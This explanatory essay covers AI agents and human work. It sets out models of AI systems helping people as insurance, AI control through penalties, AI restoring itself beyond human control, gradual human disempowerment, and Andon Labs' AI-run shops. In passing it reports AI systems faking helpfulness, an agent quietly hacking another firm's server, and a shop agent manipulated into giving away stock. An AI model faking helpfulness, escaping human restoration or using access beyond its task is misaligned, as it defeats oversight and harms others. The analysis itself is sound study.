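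The total amount of human work could grow if agents make most other things cheap, because people may then spend more on what only a person can provide, such as smaller school classes or more time with a carer. Buyers who insist on a person can also pay wages above the cost of compute, which would otherwise cap them.

But that spending has to provide a living for everyone who depends on it. US workers now receive roughly 60% of national income. Suppose buyers spent 10% of national income on work they wanted a person to do, and agents did everything else. For the same number of workers to keep their current average pay, national income would have to grow to six times its present size. If it only doubled, former accountants and programmers would be competing for the childcare jobs, and average pay would fall by two-thirds.

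## What happens as agents come to depend less on people

Buyers who insist on dealing with a person need money to spend, and voters who want a job kept for humans need a government that listens to them. People have had this money and political influence partly because companies and governments needed their work. AI agents still need people too, to build chips, run power stations and restart systems after a failure. If agents come to need people less, an arrangement that now suits both sides could break down without anyone deciding to end it.

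The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would depend on people and so treat them kindly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns that idea into a mathematical model. Lo and Zhao find that dependence can make AI systems helpful, but only if people favour the systems that have served them, and only while the systems can't recover too easily from failures on their own.

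### Helping people as insurance

In the model, families of AI systems compete for computing power. A family is all the copies that share a training recipe, and it grows when its copies earn money or attention that helps produce more copies. Each copy can put everything it earns into growth, or give up part of it to do something useful for people, such as running a public health service. Families whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common, even if the systems don't want to reproduce and never think about people.

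Being useful to people in general gives a family of AI systems no advantage over its rivals. If helpful systems make people richer, and richer people buy more AI, unhelpful families gain just as much without putting any resources into helping. To gain an advantage, a helpful family needs a benefit that its rivals don't get.

Lo and Zhao identify shared failures as one reason for agents to keep helping people. Copies in a family have the same weights and often the same data centres, so one fault can stop them all. People then decide which copies to restore. If they prefer the copies that helped them, helping works like insurance, because it takes effort in every normal period but improves a copy's chance of being restored after a failure.

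Suppose helping reduces a copy's growth by 10% in each cycle, where a cycle is one round of training and use and lasts between three months and a year. In 2% of cycles, a failure stops the whole family of copies, and people restore every copy that helps and no others. Over 50 cycles with one failure, a family in which no copies help grows fastest until the failure wipes it out. A family in which all copies help loses none of them in the failure, but its growth is 10% lower in each of the other 49 cycles. If only a fifth of the copies help, the family's growth is 2% lower in a normal cycle, and it loses four-fifths of its copies in the failure. It still ends up 13 times as large as the family in which all copies help.

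### Two thresholds

A fifth is also the most help that this insurance can sustain at those numbers. In the family that grows fastest, the share of copies that help is

helpful share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each cycle and *c* is the cost of helping. Accuracy, *s*, is the chance that people restore a helpful copy, and also the chance that they refuse an unhelpful one, so 50% is no better than tossing a coin. The last quantity, *h*, is the family's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The table keeps the failure rate at 2% and the cost at 10%.

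| People's accuracy | AI can't restore itself | Restores itself a tenth as well as people can | Restores itself a fifth as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% help | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | None |
| 90% | 8% | None | None |
| 85% | None | None | None |

The minimum accuracy is about 85.5%. Below that, unhelpful copies get restored so often that no family gains by helping, even if AI can't restore itself at all. The maximum ability of AI to restore itself is about 0.20 of people's ability. Lo and Zhao calculate that above this level, no accuracy is high enough to make helping worthwhile. The model's most surprising result is that AI loses the incentive to help while people still supply five-sixths of the restoration a helpful copy receives.

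AI could cross this threshold gradually. If people can repair only so many systems after a failure, each doubling in the number of systems halves the help available to each. A family that starts at 0.05 of human ability would be at 0.20 after two doublings, even if its technology did not improve.

Helping could also end abruptly if a family can choose between helping people and paying for its own backups. With perfect accuracy and a 10% cost, a family gets ten units of restoration for each unit of income it gives up by helping. Once a unit spent on backups gets more than ten, the fastest-growing families put all of that income into backups, and the share of copies that help drops from a fifth to zero.

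### Who pays to find out which systems are good

Someone has to spend time and money finding out which systems were helpful. Suppose 100 firms each spend $10,000 a year testing their agents. Because these firms avoid developers whose agents fail, developers make better agents, which is worth $30,000 a year to each firm. A firm that stops testing saves $10,000 and loses only about $300, since the other 99 still test. Every firm has the same reason to stop, and if they all do, each is $20,000 a year worse off.

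Economists call the benefit of such testing a public good, because it also reaches people who contribute nothing to the testing. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who judge AI carefully lose out to people who don't, unless the careful ones keep enough of the benefit for themselves. In the example, they would have to keep more than a third of it.

Even then, a few careful people can't get the process started. With a 2% failure rate and a 10% cost, at least 71% of people would have to judge perfectly before any helping was worthwhile, if everyone else restored systems at random. Below that share, careful people get nothing back for their effort.

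Firms have stronger reasons of their own to test agents than this suggests. An agent that sends invoices to the wrong customers hurts the firm that uses it, so the firm will look for that fault whatever others do. Neglect is most serious for faults that mainly harm somebody else, such as when an agent quietly hacks another company's server to finish its task.

### When help is too little

AI may do people more harm than good even if a fifth of its activity helps them. In the model, helpful activity makes the human population grow faster, while activity that serves only AI's own growth slows or reverses that population growth. Both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If a unit of help does as much good as a unit of self-serving activity does harm, and AI's influence can grow without limit, people survive in the long run only if more than half of AI's activity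 is helpful. If only a fifth is helpful, each unit of help has to do more than four times as much good as each self-serving unit does harm.

AI that depends entirely on people can't wipe them out in this model. As the human population declines, people restore fewer AI systems, so later failures shrink the AI population and reduce the pressure on people. This limit doesn't apply to AI that can restore itself and grow faster than people. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one such starting point, varying only the timing and number of failures. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one of these successful runs, five early failures held AI back while people built up their ability to restore it. In a run with only one early failure, AI grew too fast and the human population declined.

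Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of values for the failure rate, the cost of helping and the other quantities, assuming that AI could not restore itself. The AI was helpful enough in 2.4% of them. When people also gave helpful systems a fifth of their income in normal times, the figure rose to 36.4%. Nobody has measured these quantities and the ranges are only illustrative, so the percentages are not probabilities of survival. The comparison does show that a steady reward matters much more than the insurance.

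### Controlling AI instead of relying on its dependence

People can also withhold computing power from systems they think are unhelpful. Lo and Zhao give an example in which people misjudge systems 10% of the time, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, and faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%. Honest helping does best only if the penalty takes away between about 12% and 56% of an offender's growth. Systems do better to ignore a lighter penalty. A heavier one takes so much growth from helpful systems punished by mistake that faking works better.

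People also have to keep control. If they stop distinguishing between systems, and helping reduces growth by 5% per cycle, the size of the helpful families relative to the unhelpful ones falls to about 8% of its former level in 50 cycles, or 25 years at two cycles a year.

Control also requires people who can judge AI without relying on it. An appendix to the paper models how many people keep this ability, assuming that they achieve less by staying independent. The share who stay independent equals the chance of a major AI failure in a human generation, divided by the proportion by which independence reduces what someone achieves. If that reduction is 30% and the chance of a failure is 9%, then 30% of people stay independent. If AI improves and the chance falls to 3%, only 10% do. Bainbridge's plant operators lost their skills in much the same way.

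Chakraborty (2026) is more hopeful in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*. The paper starts from mutualism, the ecologists' term for a relationship that benefits both species, and adds governance, meaning institutions that keep the exchange fair and reversible. In its model, people and AI systems supply each other's needs on physical, psychological and social levels, and conflict reduces the benefit. Under certain assumptions, the system settles into the same balance from any starting point. In simulations, well-governed relationships scored highly on coexistence, with almost no domination by either side. Too little or too much governance could lead to domination, a relationship stuck at a low level of benefit, or AI with little freedom to develop.

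Both models therefore imply that stricter control isn't always better. But Chakraborty writes governance into the equations as a stabilising force, while Lo and Zhao ask who would support it and whether they would keep doing so. Lo and Zhao's model is more useful for judging how long mixed work can last, because a balance that is stable in the equations can still end when the people maintaining it lose interest.

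### How well evolution describes a market

Organisations choose AI agents deliberately, so the process is closer to breeding cattle than to natural selection. A developer can copy a good trait from one model to the next, prepare for a failure that has never happened, and withdraw a model in an afternoon. Lo and Zhao accept that selection by organisations could work in ways their model leaves out.

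Their thresholds also leave out the usual market reward, which is payment in normal times. Customers pay for agents every month, whether or not there has been a breakdown. The full version of the model includes this kind of reward, which changes the result. If people identify helpful systems with 90% accuracy, a reward of 12.5% of a system's normal income covers a 10% cost of helping, and families in which every copy helps grow fastest. At 60% accuracy, the reward would have to be 50% to cover the same cost.

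That is good news about agents that serve their customers, but agents also affect other people. An agent that lets an insurer dismiss 195 of its 200 adjusters is very helpful to the insurer, which will renew the contract. In the model, a system is helpful only if it benefits people in general, and nobody pays directly for that benefit.

The insurance argument looks even weaker given how similar the copies of a model are. It works only if some copies in a family help and others don't, but copies with the same weights and instructions often behave alike. Lo and Zhao work out the extreme case, in which every copy in a family does the same thing in each cycle. With the same 2% and 10%, helping then survives only if people are right at least 99.4% of the time, even if AI can't restore itself. If people never make mistakes, helping survives only while AI restores itself less than about 0.6% as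 well as people can.

Providers don't currently restore AI systems this way either. After an outage, a provider restarts every copy, whatever each had been doing. The nearest equivalent is a firm deciding after an incident which supplier to keep. The 2% is also a guess, because no one has recorded the kind of failure the model requires, in which every copy that people don't restore is lost.

I'd trust the direction of the argument more than any of its thresholds.

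AI that needs people will serve them only if people notice good service and reward it, and this is the point most likely to hold outside the model.

### Losing influence while keeping the job

Institutions could lose their reasons to serve people even if every agent does exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Each time AI takes over one of these roles, the institution has slightly less reason to serve them. The incentives that organisations already have are enough to cause this, without a hostile AI or a single breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future.

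Suppose the insurer's 200 adjusters strike because a new rule makes them reject valid claims. Before the insurer had an agent, a strike would have stopped all payments, and managers would have had to negotiate within days. Now the agent can process the claims without the adjusters. If the law requires a human signature, the adjusters can still halt the business, but the insurer has a strong reason to lobby against that law. If it succeeds and keeps the adjusters anyway, they pass the jobs test and the pay test but no longer have a say in how the insurer treats claims.

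Governments could also come to depend less on people. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income tax and payroll taxes. A government that got most of its money from a few AI companies would have less reason to fear unhappy workers and more reason to keep those companies happy. Governments that rely on oil revenue have often paid less attention to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was a well-established democracy before it found oil.

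Kulveit and colleagues worry most about such losses reinforcing each other. Companies that no longer need many workers can spend their profits on political influence to weaken laws, which then lets them replace more workers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) replies directly to this scenario, criticising its mechanisms and those in a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable because a gradual loss gives people years to interrupt it. China's guidelines on AI and jobs, for example, already call for slower adoption in labour-intensive industries. But protest works best early, while employers still need the protesters, and people have less to protest about then.

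Retired people are another reason to doubt the strongest version of the argument. They do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care, largely because they vote. People can evidently keep political influence after they stop being useful as workers, at least where officials obey elections. It is harder to say whether they would keep it if most voters did little paid work, since today's pensioners depend on taxes from people who work.

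People with their own reliable agents could also ask those agents how to protect their interests. This would help individuals more than societies, because a company that learns it should keep more people in charge will still lose customers if its rivals don't do the same.

The model in Lo and Zhao's appendix gives the argument some support, because the number of independent people in it falls without anyone choosing to give up control. But both the model and the argument are theoretical. Better evidence would come from comparing strikes at firms that use many agents with strikes at similar firms that use few. If workers at the firms with many agents win less often while employment stays level, workers are losing influence before they lose jobs.

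### Agents in charge of shops

Agents that did not need people would at least be able to run a small business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, have tested this ability since 2025 by putting Claude in charge of a shop in Anthropic's office lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

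The second phase used newer models and better tools, including customer records and a list of what each item had cost. Instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped too. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic doesn't report the total profit, and people still did much of the work. They approved every purchase, delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and stepped in when customers caused problems for the agent.

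One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agent was ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

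Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concludes that the agents in the company's own trials were clearly not ready to manage businesses by themselves, and that none had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff. They handled small tasks well but were poor at long-term planning. Wall Street Journal reporters later tested a vending machine run by one of the agents and persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock.

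In a larger trial in April 2026, the startup signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave $100,000 and a credit card to an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude. Luna chose the products and prices. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported word games, tote bags and books about AI on the shelves.

By September, the store had $60,000 left of its initial $100,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and revenue far below the cost of running the AI. Some of the other $40,000 presumably paid for opening stock, but at the same rate the remaining $60,000 would last only seven or eight months.

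Andon Labs aims for businesses without human decision-makers, though people still do the physical work, according to Fortune (2026). In practice, the staff make decisions too. A clerk managed by an AI agent said, "It's almost like I'm running the store", as quoted by Slashdot. He sometimes ignores the agent's instructions to check something in the back, because that would leave the shop floor unattended. The agent has also mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster and repeatedly asked him to remove it. He still considers it a decent manager and praises its flexibility when staff need time off.

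In August the agent moved to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the agent had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the agent issued repeated warnings and recommended the dismissal, but that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey adds that the episode shows that agents have difficulty acting without a direct prompt, which is a serious weakness in a manager.

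It isn't clear how much the agent decides alone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says the agent approved orders for tinned seafood and changes to staff schedules without asking anyone. The SFGate reporter wrote that people rubber-stamp all its decisions. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, particularly when its owner benefits from the publicity. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. If that is right, $40,000 was cheap for an advertising campaign, and the startup has had little reason to insist on profit.

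Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a strong first two weeks, but a new AI-run café attracts curious visitors even if it is badly managed. In September Andon Labs opened its software, Pion, to outside businesses through a waiting list. A person sets the strategy, and a lead agent divides the work among other agents with access to email, phones and bank accounts. Darth Sahara reported on a Russian technology site that the projects were still losing money (*Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*, 2026).

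None of these businesses is close to undercutting human competitors the way agent-only firms do in the model by Imas and colleagues. The agents can order stock, set prices and hire staff, but they have not combined these tasks into a business that pays for itself. That is a bigger obstacle than the law, since one human director can be enough to meet legal requirements.

The trials are weak evidence of what agents could do in a business that suited them. Running a shop takes physical work, and many new shops with human managers also lose money. A fairer test would give a person and an agent the same budget and similar premises, or use a business with no physical work, such as bookkeeping. The office shop's results also come from models released in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

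Such a test could also measure how well an agent recovers from trouble, the most important quantity in Lo and Zhao's model. The researchers could cancel a supplier, lock an account or disable the checkout, and count how many of these problems the agent fixes before a person steps in. When a checkout tool broke at the San Francisco shop, the agent reported it to its human board.
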